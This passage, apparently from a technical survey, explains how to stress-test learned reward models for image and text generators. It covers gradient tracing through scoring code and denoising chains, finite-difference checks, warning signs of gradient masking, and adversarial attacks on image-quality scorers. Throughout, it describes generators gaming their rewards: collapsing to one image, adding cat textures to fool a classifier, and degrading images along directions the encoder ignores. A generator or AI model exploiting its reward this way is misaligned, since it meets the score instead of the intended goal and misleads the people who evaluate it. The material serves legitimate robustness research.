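The physical simulations give a cleaner comparison of the two methods as optimizers, though their rewards are hand-written and much simpler than a neural network. In one task from Suh and colleagues, a block pushes another towards a target through a spring-like contact. Pathwise gradients did better with a soft spring, and score-function gradients did better with one a hundred times stiffer. In another task, a ball strikes a pivoting bar to transfer as much momentum as possible. The pathwise optimizer followed the rising reward past the point where the ball misses the bar, and could not recover. The score-function optimizer settled at a safe distance from that point because some of its samples had already missed. The two methods can therefore reach different solutions, and more computing time may not change that.

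Onoda and colleagues repeated these experiments and then tested standard simulated robots with deliberately stiff contacts. Score-function gradients alone did worst on a cart balancing a pole, but they beat pathwise gradients alone on a one-legged hopper. On a four-legged robot, both did poorly compared with a mixture of the two. The main obstacle on these robots was noise, as in the ripple, and the bias seen on the staircase seemed to matter little. The better method for an attack therefore depends on the reward model and the policy.

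A mixture is an obvious compromise, but it can inherit the failure of the staircase. The usual recipe gives the pathwise estimate a weight of

$$\alpha = \frac{V_0}{V_0 + V_1},$$

where $V_0$ and $V_1$ are the measured variances of the score-function and pathwise estimates. On the staircase $V_1$ is zero, so $\alpha$ is 1 and the mixture consists entirely of the estimate that is always 0. Onoda and colleagues found a milder version of this near collisions, even with a thousand samples. Their remedy is to drop the pathwise estimate whenever the scores vary more than the gradients can account for.

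## Finding where the gradient is lost between reward and policy

When pathwise training doesn't raise the reward, the gradient may have failed inside the reward model, in the scoring code around it, or in the generator's sampling chain. Only the first is a property of the reward model. The other two depend on how an engineer connected the model to a particular generator, so another pipeline may not have them, and the same exploits would then be easy to reach.

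### What happens when the gradient works

Early results with image generators show why a flat curve is suspicious. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) introduced DRaFT in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* and used it to train Stable Diffusion against a classifier that rates the beauty of images from 1 to 10. DRaFT raised the score more than 200 times faster than DDPO, a score-function method. The images improved at first, but eventually the generator produced very similar high-scoring pictures for every prompt.

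A month later, Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues (2023) introduced AlignProp in *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation*. They trained on a reward model of human preferences and reached a score of 2.8 in 48 minutes, while DDPO needed about 23 hours on the same hardware. When they backpropagated the gradient through all the denoising steps, the generator collapsed within two epochs and drew the same image for every prompt. They avoided this by stopping the gradient after a random number of steps.

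Much of the early rise was real improvement. People judged AlignProp's images to be higher quality than the original model's in 79% of comparisons. A fast rise therefore shows only that following the gradient raises the reward, and the reference judgement is needed to tell whether the rise comes from an exploit. In one experiment, Clark and colleagues deliberately looked for exploits by training the generator to draw animals such as mice that an ordinary image classifier would label as cats. The animals mostly kept their shapes but took on cat-like textures, because the classifier relied on texture.

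Recent work still reports over-optimization. *Text2Stereo* (2025) repeats the claim that full backpropagation leads to collapse. *Explore or Converge?* (2026) describes repeated structures and exaggerated local patterns, which it attributes to passing the same reward through every denoising step. That can't be the whole explanation, because *GARDO* shows similar damage from reinforcement learning, which doesn't backpropagate the reward. In that work, a generator rewarded for legible text produced noisy images with blurry backgrounds. Clark and colleagues attribute the collapse to deficiencies in the reward, which seems more accurate.

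A pathwise run that stays flat for thousands of steps is thus unusual. It may have an ordinary cause, such as a learning rate that is far too small or a heavy penalty for leaving the original policy, which an engineer can easily rule out by changing the setting. If the run is still flat, the next step is to trace the gradient.

### Walking back from the score

Lamba, Ravish and colleagues (2026) write in *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* that a learned reward model can give a dense, differentiable signal for any generated image. Most pathwise training assumes this. The trace checks whether the signal exists and how far it travels from the reward back toward the policy.

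Let $z_1,\dots,z_K$ be the successive values in the computation, from the generator's first sampling step to the final score $z_K = R$. Backpropagation starts with $d_K = 1$ and applies

$$d_{k-1} = \Big(\frac{\partial z_k}{\partial z_{k-1}}\Big)^{\!\top} d_k,$$

so that $d_k$ is the gradient of the score with respect to stage $k$. The engineer saves every $d_k$ separately for each output in the batch, since an average can hide outputs that have no gradient at all.

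The length of $d_k$ is a poor thing to compare between stages, because it depends on units. Dividing pixel values by 255 changes the gradient 255-fold without losing any information. It works better to take a second output for the same prompt, with stage values $z'_k$, and compute

$$s_k = \big|\,d_k \cdot (z'_k - z_k)\,\big|.$$

This is the change in score that the gradient at stage $k$ predicts for a move to the second output. At the final stage it equals the actual difference between the two scores. Any linear stage, such as rescaling or resizing, leaves $s_k$ exactly as it was, while a nonlinear stage may raise or lower it. If the average over many pairs falls by several orders of magnitude from one stage to the next, that is where the gradient disappears. (A healthy $s_k$ doesn't prove that the gradient points towards higher scores, which takes a separate check.)

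| Stage, walking back from the score | Gradient to save | Where a failure belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Final score to raw output | With respect to the reward model's raw score or logit | Scoring code |
| Raw output to model input | With respect to the prepared image or the token embeddings | Reward model |
| Model input to generator output | With respect to the image or tokens before any preparation | Scoring code |
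| Generator output to each sampling step | With respect to each partly denoised image, or each token's logits | Sampling chain |
| Sampling steps to parameters | With respect to the trainable weights | Sampling chain |

The log should also count exact zeros, infinities and missing gradients. Missing gradients are easy to overlook because scoring code that passes an image to an outside library may break the gradient path without raising an error, and other code may then treat the missing gradient as zero.

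Two substitutions help confirm the result. The first removes the generator and uses gradient ascent on the reward to change an image's pixels, or continuous token embeddings, directly. If the score rises, even if the image turns into noise, the gradient from the score back to the output works, and the fault lies in the sampling chain. The second keeps the generator and replaces the reward with something simple and smooth, such as average brightness. If pathwise training can't raise that either, the reward model isn't the problem. Clark and colleagues did something similar for another purpose when they rewarded images for differing from their own rotations, and the generator learned to draw stylized black-and-white pictures.

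Once the trace shows which stage is broken, the usual repair is to replace that stage with a smooth approximation on the backward pass only, as Athalye and colleagues did with classifiers. If exploits then appear, masking caused the flat curve, but if none appear, the approximation may just be poor.

### Thresholds, clipping and counts

A score that counts things or compares them with a threshold is constant almost everywhere, like the staircase in the previous section. ReDiF's file-size and sharpness rewards are clear examples. The main reward was for producing images close to those that a slower "teacher" generator made from the same starting noise. Tighkhorshid and colleagues added either the file-size or the sharpness reward to it as a preference.

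The file-size reward is

$$R_{\text{jpeg}}(I) = -\frac{\text{size of the JPEG file in kB}}{100},$$

with the encoder set to quality 95. JPEG encoding rounds numbers to integers and then packs them into bytes, so a small enough change to the image almost never changes the size.

The sharpness reward is computed entirely from comparisons and counts. A pixel is an edge pixel if its brightness differs from a neighbour's by at least 0.08 and brightness varies by at least 0.15 within the surrounding five-by-five window. An edge pixel counts as sharp if its largest brightness difference from a neighbour is at least half the window's brightness range. The reward is the proportion of edge pixels that are sharp, reduced if edge pixels make up less than 1% of the image.

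The gradient of both rewards is therefore zero, but PPO could still follow them. With the file-size term, images lost fine detail and moved towards large areas of nearly uniform, dark colour. With the sharpness term, edges became sharper and images kept their detail. The evidence is images for two prompts, with no quality measurements, so it shows that PPO can follow these rewards but not how much the preferences reduced image quality.

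Both rewards also have degenerate solutions. The smallest file is a flat field of colour. The sharpness score can rise because the generator adds halos and grain, or because it removes soft edges, which improves the ratio without sharpening anything. The safeguard against this takes effect only when fewer than 1% of pixels are edges. Tighkhorshid and colleagues point out that the degenerate solution lies in the same direction as the intended effect. An optimizer that steadily reduces file size therefore also moves towards an exploit, and nothing in the reward marks where the intended effect becomes the exploit.

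The total reward is the resemblance to the teacher plus a weighted file-size preference. The preference has no gradient, so the gradient of the total is the gradient of the resemblance. A pathwise run would raise the total without putting any direct pressure on the file-size term, and the healthy-looking curve could badly mislead a tester. An engineer should therefore trace each term of a combined reward separately. Even when every term has a gradient, one can outweigh another. Clark and colleagues combined three reward models whose gradients differed so much in size that they ended up with weights of 10, 2 and 0.05.

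Clipping is a milder version of the same problem. If the scoring code limits pixel values to the range from 0 to 1, any pixel outside that range has a gradient of zero. Heavily saturated images are a common exploit and have many pixels at the limits, so the gradient fades as the generator approaches the exploit. When clipping is the cause, the share of pixel gradients that are exactly zero matches the share of clipped pixels. For testing, it is enough to treat the clip as the identity on the backward pass.

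A count, such as file size in bytes, needs a more elaborate differentiable stand-in. Clark and colleagues rewrote JPEG compression in differentiable form and measured the distance between an image and its compressed copy. Penalizing this distance in training gave simple images with plain backgrounds, while rewarding it gave images full of fine texture and, when pushed too far, an octopus with more than eight arms. The distance is not the file size, so a tester who uses it to attack a file-size reward has to score the resulting images with the real encoder.

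A tester can also train a network as the stand-in. *VARD* (Dai, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) trains one to predict the finished image's reward from a partly denoised image, then sends the gradient through it. This method can optimize image compressibility and the variety of structures in generated proteins. The network has to be retrained repeatedly because its predictions become inaccurate as the generator changes. The method closely resembles Papernot's attack through a substitute model and has the same weakness, since an attack may find nothing only because the substitute is poor.

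### Discrete tokens

With text, the gradient is usually lost where the software picks a token from the policy's logits. The trace would show a clearly nonzero $s_k$ at the reward model's token embeddings but no gradient at those logits.

The usual remedy is the Gumbel-softmax. As *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, adding a certain kind of random noise $G_i$ to each logit and picking the largest is an exact way to sample a token. The Gumbel-softmax replaces the pick with a smooth blend,

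$$y_i = \frac{\exp\big((\ell_i + G_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((\ell_j + G_j)/\tau\big)},$$

where $\ell_i$ is the logit of token $i$. At a low temperature $\tau$ the blend is almost a single token, and at a high one it spreads over many. *Estimating and Orthogonalizing Unknown Pre-training Gradients for Continual Fine-tuning* (2026) does this at every step of generation, so that a gradient can flow from a whole generated text back to the prompt.

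The reward model then receives blends of tokens that it was not trained on, and may give them scores that no real text would get. Straight-through estimation avoids this. *GO-GenZip* (2026), which uses the method to choose what data to sample and compress, describes it as a discrete choice on the forward pass with soft probabilities on the backward pass. The score is then correct, but the gradient is still an approximation. Whichever method a tester uses, only the original reward model's score for the final, ordinary text counts as evidence of an exploit. Both methods also need the reward model to share the policy's vocabulary. Otherwise, the software has to turn the tokens into text and tokenize it again, which breaks the gradient a second time.

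A relaxation can be in place and still pass almost nothing back. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) tried a version of the Gumbel-softmax in a model that plays chess, and found that at a temperature of 1 the samples hardly varied, because the model's first choice nearly always won. Suppose there are two tokens and the first leads by 8 logits. With equal noise on both, the slope of the blend with respect to that lead is

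$$\frac{y(1-y)}{\tau},$$

which is 0.0003 at $\tau = 1$ and 0.026 at $\tau = 4$. Raising the temperature thus restores the gradient about 78-fold. It does nothing for variety, since dividing everything by $\tau$ doesn't change which token is largest, and the second token still wins only 0.03% of the time. The chess model's training divided the logits by 4 before adding the noise. In the two-token example, that would let the second token win 12% of the time. The price is that the policy no longer samples from its own distribution. A tester should log the probability of the top token along with the gradient, because a very confident policy can look just like a masked reward model.

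### Saturation and randomness in the scorer

Saturation looks different in the trace because $s_K$ is tiny from the start. If the logits differ but the scores barely do, the final sigmoid is responsible, and the tester should attack the logit instead. Whether this counts as a fault of the reward model depends on where the sigmoid came from. Often the sigmoid is a line of scoring code that another user would leave out.

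Random cropping, added noise and dropout (which switches off a random part of a network) make the gradient vary from one pass to the next. The symptom is easy to measure: score the same output twice with different random draws and compute the cosine similarity $\rho$ between the two gradients. If each gradient is a common part plus independent noise, the average of $m$ gradients has a cosine similarity with the common part of about

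$$\sqrt{\frac{m\rho}{1+(m-1)\rho}}.$$

When $\rho = 0.05$, averaging a hundred gradients raises the similarity from 0.22 for a single gradient to 0.92. Testers can either average gradients this way or, if the real pipeline also runs without the randomness, switch it off.

Randomness may mask the gradient less than expected. Clark and colleagues tried dropout rates as high as 95% in the beauty classifier, hoping to keep the images diverse, but the generator still collapsed. This is probably because training draws fresh randomness at every step, so the optimizer averages it out over many steps. If a run with a randomized scorer stays flat, an engineer should look for another cause as well.

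### The denoising chain

An image generator may run the same network 50 times to make one image, and the gradient has to pass back through every run. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Design Space of Reward Backpropagation for Flow Matching*, write the factor that each step contributes as

$$I - (\sigma_i - \sigma_{i-1})\,\frac{\partial v_\theta(x_i)}{\partial x_i},$$

where $x_i$ is the partly denoised image, $\sigma_i$ its noise level and $v_\theta$ the network's output. The product can grow or shrink exponentially. If each factor stretched the gradient by 10%, fifty of them would multiply it by 117, and if each shrank it by 10%, only 0.5% would remain.

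Clark and colleagues found that the gradient's norm in Stable Diffusion grew as they backpropagated through more sampling steps, and that results got worse beyond five steps. After equal numbers of training steps, the average score on a human-preference reward model was 0.347 when the gradient went through only the last sampling step, 0.350 for five steps, 0.312 for thirty and 0.303 for all fifty. The model scored 0.270 before this training. Strictly limiting the gradient's norm helped the fifty-step version a great deal and made almost no difference to the one-step version. A simple test for exploding gradients is therefore to change the limit and see whether the reward curve changes.

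Measuring the gradient's norm is not enough, because its direction changes too. Beyond about thirty steps, the gradient was almost perpendicular to the one from the last step alone. Two pathwise runs on the same reward model and generator can therefore start in unrelated directions.

*Reward Score Matching* (2026) notes that if the gradient is truncated to the last $K$ steps, the earlier steps get no guidance from the reward. Those steps still change, because every step uses the same weights. Clark and colleagues had to use the trained weights for at least 10 to 20 of the 50 steps to see substantial changes in the images, even though the gradient had come from only the final steps. Still, Prabhudesai and colleagues found that early steps mostly determine what an image depicts, while late steps mostly determine its fine detail. A truncated run is therefore probably better at finding exploits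 in texture than in content.

The two groups disagree about how many steps to use. Prabhudesai and colleagues got an average reward of 2.91 with one step, 3.14 with ten and 3.30 with a random number up to fifty, the opposite of the trend Clark and colleagues saw. Both fine-tuned versions of Stable Diffusion by training small sets of added weights, and it isn't clear what explains the difference. Someone testing a reward model should try several step counts before trusting a flat reward curve.

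Newer methods take shortcuts through the chain, and the shortcuts can fail separately. ReFL scores a one-step guess at the finished image, so the reward model may be scoring a blurrier image than the real output. LeapAlign scores the real image but sends the gradient through an approximate one. Wang and colleagues show that when these two images are far apart, the gradient direction becomes unreliable and training becomes unstable. The distance between the scored image and the image that carried the gradient is therefore the quantity to log. Their remedy, FlowBP, replays the original denoising steps exactly and differentiates only a few of them, so the gradient passes through at most one of the factors above. On one large generator it raised the reward faster and further than the earlier methods, which also makes it a stronger attack. A reward model that resisted DRaFT hasn't necessarily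 been through the hardest pathwise test available.

Reinforcement learning avoids the chain of derivatives. *DiffusionNFT* (2025) shows that Flow-GRPO, a version of GRPO for image generators, estimates the same kind of gradient as reward backpropagation but treats the remaining denoising steps as a black box, which gives it higher variance. If Flow-GRPO raises a reward that pathwise training can't, the problem is in one or more of the derivatives. This test can't identify which, because Flow-GRPO uses neither the reward model's derivative nor the sampler's.

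### What the ReDiF comparison can and cannot settle

That ambiguity also limits the ReDiF comparison in the previous section, where PPO reached a better FID than pathwise training every time. The pathwise runs had a shortened backward pass and a sampler without added noise, and Tighkhorshid and colleagues say that the comparison measures these differences together. On ImageNet-64, the learning rate was also lower for pathwise training, at 0.0001 compared with 0.0003 for PPO. So we can't tell whether the reward's gradient, the shortened backward pass or the settings held pathwise training back.

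The gradient clearly worked to some extent on ImageNet-64, where pathwise training lowered the FID from the untrained eight-step generator's 35.04 to 21.72 or less. It is harder to tell on COCO, where pathwise training with a single image encoder as the reward ended at 31.82, slightly worse than the untrained five-step generator's 31.45. If the reward rose during that run, the generator may have been exploiting it. If the reward stayed flat, the gradient may have failed somewhere. FID measures only the quality and variety of images, so distinguishing these cases requires the reward curve as well.

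In a COCO run planned for 20 epochs, PPO had produced artifacts by epoch 35, and the reward did not penalize them. They point to a kind of exploit that no gradient trace will find. Tighkhorshid and colleagues explain that some changes to an image don't affect an encoder's output. If $J_f$ is the matrix of the encoder's derivatives, any small change $\delta$ with $J_f\,\delta = 0$ leaves the encoding, and hence the reward, the same to first order. Once the generator has matched the teacher in everything the encoder registers, it can change the image in these directions and keep its high score while the image gets worse. Using several encoders reduces the problem, since a change must then leave every encoding the same to go unpenalized, but doesn't remove it.

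The reward's gradient is correctly zero along such a direction because the reward is flat there, so repairing the pipeline would change nothing. The score stays high while the reference judgement falls. A tester therefore has to apply the reference judgement throughout a run, including the stretches where the reward has stopped changing.

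## Checking whether the reward model's gradients can be trusted

A gradient can reach the policy's weights at full strength and still point in a useless direction. The trace in the previous section wouldn't detect this, because it measures only where the gradient disappears. Two further checks can detect it. The first compares the score changes the gradient predicts with those that actually occur. The second compares several attacks to find cases where a weaker method beats a stronger one. Both use only the reward model's scores, so a tester can run them on hundreds of outputs without collecting reference judgements.

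### A finite-difference test

Let $x$ be an output in a form the reward model can differentiate, such as pixels or token embeddings, and let $r(x)$ be its raw score. For a direction $u$ of length 1, the gradient implies a slope of $\nabla r(x)\cdot u$. The slope that the score really has over a distance $h$ is

$$q(h) = \frac{r(x+hu)-r(x)}{h}.$$

The two differ for two reasons:

$$q(h) \approx \nabla r(x)\cdot u + \frac{h}{2}\,u^{\top}Hu \pm \frac{\eta\,|r(x)|}{h},$$

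where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives and $\eta$ is the relative rounding error of the number format. Curvature matters most when $h$ is large, and rounding when $h$ is small. With a score near 1 and $h = 0.0001$, rounding contributes an error of roughly 0.0006 in 32-bit arithmetic and about 40 in bfloat16. The test therefore needs at least 32-bit precision throughout.

The check also needs a range of values for $h$. If $q(h)$ disagrees with the predicted slope even at the smallest usable $h$, the software is computing the wrong gradient, perhaps because someone left a substitute gradient in the backward pass. If the two agree at small $h$ but disagree at larger $h$, the gradient is correct but describes only a tiny neighbourhood. The staircase and the ripple from earlier show what to expect, as does $1-\cos(2\pi x)$, which will matter below.

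| | Staircase $\lfloor x\rfloor$ at 0.5 | Ripple $x+0.1\sin(1000x)$ at 0 | $1-\cos(2\pi x)$ at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope from the gradient | 0 | 101 | 0 |
| $q(h)$ at $h=0.00001$ | 0 | 101 | 0.0002 |
| $q(h)$ at $h=0.001$ | 0 | 85 | 0.02 |
| $q(h)$ at $h=0.01$ | 0 | −4.4 | 0.2 |
| $q(h)$ at $h=0.1$ | 0 | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| $q(h)$ at $h=0.5$ | 2 | 0.9 | 4 |
| $q(h)$ at $h=1$ | 1 | 1.1 | 0 |

All three gradients pass at the smallest $h$, but all are useless to an optimizer that moves in steps of 0.1 or more. Testing a single large $h$ is also unreliable, because the cosine has returned to its starting value by the last row.

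A reasonable measure of how far the gradient can be trusted is the largest $h$ up to which $q(h)$ stays within a factor of two of the predicted slope. If this is much shorter than the distance a typical training update moves the output, the gradient can't guide training, even if it is accurate locally.

The gradient's own direction is the natural one to test first, since the predicted slope along it equals the gradient's length. Random directions are a poor choice in high dimensions, because the predicted slope along them is so small that rounding error may be larger than it. A more informative second choice is the direction towards a better-scoring output for the same prompt, because the score must rise somewhere along the way.

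Passing this test shows that the gradient is accurate over the distances tried, but following the gradient may still miss exploits that lie beyond a region of lower scores.

### The five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues listed five behaviours they found in classifiers with obfuscated gradients. The list also applies to reward models if an attack's success is measured by a rise in score instead of a wrong label. A tester takes a few hundred outputs from the policy and lets each attack change them by at most $\epsilon$ in any pixel or embedding coordinate. The gain is the highest score the attack reaches minus the starting score. Every attack must start from the same outputs and use the same $\epsilon$, and should work on the raw score, because a final sigmoid would compress differences in score.

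| Test | What to compare | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| One step or many | One step of size $\epsilon$ along the sign of the gradient, and 100 or more smaller steps | The single step gains more |
| Black-box or white-box | Random search or an attack computed on another reward model, and the best gradient attack | The black-box attack gains more |
| Unlimited change | Gradient ascent with no limit, and the best score known for that prompt | The ascent falls short |
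| Random sampling | The best of 100,000 random changes, and the gradient attack | Random changes succeed where the gradient fails |
| Larger budget | The same gradient attack at several values of $\epsilon$ | The gain stays flat or falls |

An attack with many steps recomputes the gradient at each step, so it should beat a single-step attack. If it doesn't, it has probably become stuck at a local maximum. For a fair comparison, the small steps must add up to at least $\epsilon$. Gomes adds that if many steps succeed where one step achieves almost nothing, the gradient at the starting point is unreliable. The normal gap between the two attacks depends on the architecture, so it helps to run both on an ordinary reward model of the same kind.

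A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, and so should never do worse. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks Against Image Quality Assessment Models* (Ran, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple black-box attack. It first shifts every pixel value up or down by 3/255 at random, then repeatedly rewrites random square patches, keeping a change only if it moves the score in the intended direction. The attack fooled all four image-quality models tested, but images that fooled one model did not fool the others. A failed transfer attack is therefore weak evidence of robustness, and random search is the better comparison when the tester can run thousands of queries per output.

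The test with unlimited change needs the most adjustment. An attacker who can change an image without limit can defeat any classifier, for example by turning every image grey, so the attack should succeed every time. A reward has no natural maximum like this, but for most prompts the tester knows at least one output with a high score. If gradient ascent from a poor output can't reach that score, the optimizer is failing.

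Random sampling should do very badly on outputs with many dimensions, as the earlier image example showed, so even a tie with the gradient attack would suggest that the gradients are unreliable.

The last test works because a larger $\epsilon$ allows every change that a smaller one did, so the best attainable score can't fall. If the attack's gain falls as $\epsilon$ grows, the attack has missed a better change that it found at a smaller $\epsilon$. A flat curve is less conclusive, because the larger $\epsilon$ may not make a higher score possible.

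Gomes ran several of these tests on real networks, and the results show that the signs need not appear together, so one sign is enough reason to investigate even if another is absent. When the limit on the attack doubled from 8/255 to 16/255, the accuracy of an ordinary adversarially trained classifier fell from 29.5% to 8.0%. A published defence called Adversarial Interpolation fell only from 73.5% to 70.0%, and still classified 4% of images correctly when the attack had no limit. AutoAttack, a standard battery of strong attacks, reduced the defence's accuracy to 39% at the smaller limit, which shows that it was masking its gradients. Yet the black-box attack that Gomes used left its accuracy at 73%, about the same as the gradient attack did.

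### How training can produce misleading gradients

Obfuscated gradients follow from a model's design. Training can also produce masking in a perfectly ordinary network, as Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, showed for classifiers trained against a one-step attack. Such training minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L\big(x+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x,y)),\,y\big)\big],$$

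where $L$ is the classification loss. This quantity is small if no nearby image fools the network. It is also small if plenty of nearby images fool the network but the single gradient step doesn't land on one. The objective can't distinguish the two, and a flexible network can reach either.

Tramèr and colleagues examined Inception v3, a large ImageNet classifier that Kurakin and others had trained in this way for an earlier study. It misclassified 22.0% of clean images. Each attack below could change each pixel by up to 16/256.

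| Attack on the adversarially trained network | Error rate |
|---|---|
| One gradient step on the network itself | 26.6% |
| One gradient step on a different network, then transferred | 35.2–36.3% |
| Two gradient steps on the network itself | 58.3% |
| One random step, then one gradient step | 64.8% |

The first row alone would suggest an almost perfect defence. The last two rows show that replacing the first of two gradient steps with a random step made the attack stronger, so the gradient at the original image was worse for the attack than a random direction. The loss had sharp kinks close to the images, and a small random move was enough to escape them.

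Training had weakened the attack itself, so the network had not simply adapted to one kind of attack. Perturbations computed on it were weak against other networks too. They produced an error rate of 31.1% on an undefended Inception v4, compared with 39.2% for perturbations computed on the ordinary Inception v3.

Adding the random step to the training attack does not fix the problem. Tramèr and colleagues tried it on handwritten digits and got over 90% accuracy against that attack, but only 18.0% against an attack with 20 steps. Taking some of the training examples from other, fixed networks, whose gradients the trained network cannot influence, did help. The worst error rate under transferred attacks fell from 40.8% to about 34%, although the network remained vulnerable to stronger white-box attacks.

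Later researchers have tried to keep one-step training because it takes little computation. *Single-step Adversarial training with Dropout Scheduling* (2020) attributes the masking to overfitting on the one-step examples and varies the amount of dropout during training to prevent it. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) adds penalty terms instead. Both papers report networks that also withstand multi-step attacks.

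Hardening a model by penalizing the size of its gradient can in practice be equivalent to one-step adversarial training, though the two methods look different.

### Image-quality scorers with a gradient penalty

The best worked example comes from networks that predict how highly people would rate a picture's quality without seeing an undistorted original. These scorers are reward models in the sense used here, with human ratings as the reference judgement. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on No-Reference Image Quality Models*, set out to make them more robust. They start from a theorem about how far an attacker can move the score $f$ by changing each pixel of $x$ by at most $\epsilon$:

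$$\text{largest possible change in } f \;\approx\; \epsilon \sum_i \left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right| .$$

The sum runs over all pixel values and is written $\|\nabla_x f(x)\|_1$. The proof uses the first-order change in the score under a perturbation $\delta$, which is $\delta^{\top}\nabla_x f(x)$. This change is largest when every pixel moves by $\epsilon$ in the direction of the sign of its gradient entry.

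The obvious next step is to add $\lambda\|\nabla_x f(x)\|_1^2$ to the training loss, with $\lambda$ setting the weight. This requires differentiating a gradient, which is expensive, so Liu and colleagues use a finite difference:

$$\lambda\left|\frac{f(x+h\,d)-f(x)}{h}\right|^2, \qquad d=\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x f(x)),\quad h=0.01.$$

The numerator is the change in score that a one-step attack of size $h$ causes. The penalty therefore trains the scorer against a one-step attack, and the score change can shrink in either of the two ways Tramèr and colleagues described.

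The theorem doesn't rule out gradient masking, because it holds only where the gradient hardly changes within a distance of $\epsilon$. For example, let $f(x)=1-\cos(2\pi x/\epsilon)$ and start at $x=0$. The slope there is zero, so the theorem predicts no change, but at $x=\epsilon/2$ the score has risen by 2. The error of the first-order formula is at most half of $\epsilon^2$ times the maximum curvature, and for this function that bound is $2\pi^2$, or about 20, however small $\epsilon$ is. A gradient attack that starts exactly at 0 never moves, but half of all random points within $\epsilon$ score above 1.

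Real networks are unlikely to have a trough at every image. The penalty did reduce the gradient on test images the scorers had not trained on, and it may well have flattened the surroundings too. But the size of the gradient at an image doesn't show whether the surroundings are flat, so attacks are needed to test this.

Liu and colleagues trained four scorers with and without the penalty and attacked each version with four methods. The table gives the root mean square change in score over the test images, on a scale where human ratings run from 0 to 100. Each cell shows the change without the penalty, then with it.

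| Scorer | Iterative white-box | One-step white-box | Black-box, image-specific | Black-box, one pattern for all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyperIQA | 6.4 → 0.13 | 19.2 → 7.9 | 13.7 → 10.1 | 10.6 → 8.1 |
| DBCNN | 64.0 → 14.5 | 32.8 → 19.1 | 6.5 → 5.3 | 14.8 → 10.9 |
| LinearityIQA | 115.7 → 80.9 | 48.1 → 37.0 | 14.8 → 12.4 | 20.8 → 19.4 |
| MANIQA | 0.08 → 0.19 | 15.5 → 6.6 | 7.8 → 6.7 | 5.8 → 5.6 |

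HyperIQA with the penalty shows the first two warning signs. The iterative attack barely changes its score, but a single-step attack changes it by 7.9 and an attack computed on a different network changes it by 10.1. Of the two white-box attacks on DBCNN, the iterative one worked better without the penalty and the single-step one worked better with it.

However, MANIQA and HyperIQA show the same odd order without a penalty (0.08, 15.5 and 7.8 for MANIQA). Penalized LinearityIQA shows the order expected from working gradients, with 80.9 for the iterative attack and 37.0 for the single-step attack. Something other than the penalty must explain at least part of the pattern.

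The most likely explanation is that the attacks had different perturbation budgets. The one-step attack could change each pixel by up to 0.005. The iterative attack had no fixed limit and instead traded the change in score against a similarity measure with a weight of 1,000,000. The attack that added a single pattern to every image used a scale of 0.04, eight times the one-step limit. Liu and colleagues chose these settings to keep most attacked images visually close to the originals, which does not make the attacks equally strong.

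MANIQA's result may have an even simpler cause. Its raw scores run from 0 to 1, unlike those of the other scorers. If the attack used these raw scores with the same weight of 1,000,000, similarity would count for far more relative to the score than it did with the other scorers, and the attack would hardly change the image. A very small score change would then not be evidence about MANIQA's gradients. The table is a good reason to test these scorers further, but it does not prove masking.

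Liu and colleagues conclude that the penalty significantly improves robustness in most cases, and they attribute MANIQA's slight deterioration under the iterative attack to biases among the test images. They also observe that the penalty helps more against white-box attacks than black-box ones. They think this is because existing black-box attacks are weaker, which leaves less to improve.

That explanation fits DBCNN and LinearityIQA but not HyperIQA. Before the penalty, the image-specific black-box attack changed HyperIQA's score more than twice as much as the iterative attack did, so the black-box result had more room to improve. Yet the penalty reduced the black-box change by only 26%, compared with 98% for the iterative change. Masking would produce this kind of difference, although unequal budgets could also contribute.

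Two results suggest that the improvement is real. The penalty reduced the score change by 4% to 26% in all eight black-box comparisons, whose attacks did not use the scorer's own gradient. Liu and colleagues also ran an iterative version of the one-step attack on HyperIQA at increasing strengths. The attack's effect generally grew with strength, as expected, and the penalized HyperIQA stayed more stable throughout.

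In their supplementary experiments, the strength of a one-step attack on DBCNN depended on what the attack optimized. Directly raising or lowering the score moved it by 32.8, while maximizing the squared difference from the original score moved it by 14.6, and maximizing the absolute difference moved it by 13.1. The squared difference has zero gradient at the original image, which probably explains the weaker result. A tester who used this objective could easily mistake a flaw in the attack for gradient masking in the reward model.

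### Later tests of the same penalty

In *Robustness as Architecture*, Meleshin, Chistyakova and colleagues (2025) retested the penalty as a baseline for their own defence. They ran one-step and eight-step gradient attacks on three scorers.

| Scorer | Reduction in the eight-step attack's gain | Correlation with human ratings, without → with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| LinearityIQA | 19% | 0.926 → 0.904 |
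| KonCept | 79% | 0.915 → 0.794 |
| TReS | 31% | 0.918 → 0.887 |

The eight-step attack raised scores more than the one-step attack on every scorer, so the first warning sign did not appear. This is only partly reassuring, because Meleshin and colleagues give a step size of 1/255 for both attacks, and at that setting eight steps can move a pixel much further than one. The penalty also reduced the gain from the eight-step attack, which is better evidence and suggests that it does more than defeat single-step attacks. KonCept gained the most robustness but also lost the most accuracy.

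They also tried a universal pattern and a spatial distortion, but no attack that searches by querying the scorer. *Guardians of Image Quality* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2024) benchmarks 25 defences for image-quality scorers. It includes five black-box attacks and also tests attackers who know about the defence, but the gradient penalty is not among the defences it covers.

*SEGA* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), which includes two researchers who also worked on the penalty, introduces a stronger transferred attack. Because raw gradients are noisy, the attack averages the gradients of several other scorers over random noise added to the image, then takes one step. On DBCNN, it reduced the rank correlation between scores before and after the attack to 0.56, compared with 0.75 for the best earlier transferred attack. These targets had no defence, but the black-box columns in the 2024 table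 probably still understate what an attacker can do.

Evidence from classifiers is mildly encouraging. Gomes tested a similar penalty, on the derivatives of a classifier's outputs, at three strengths. At the strongest setting, accuracy was 22% under a black-box attack, 18.5% under a one-step gradient attack, 13% under a many-step gradient attack and 10% under AutoAttack. This is the order expected when gradients are reliable, and AutoAttack lowered accuracy only 3 points more than the many-step attack. The robustness was real but modest, and accuracy on clean images was only 63.5%.

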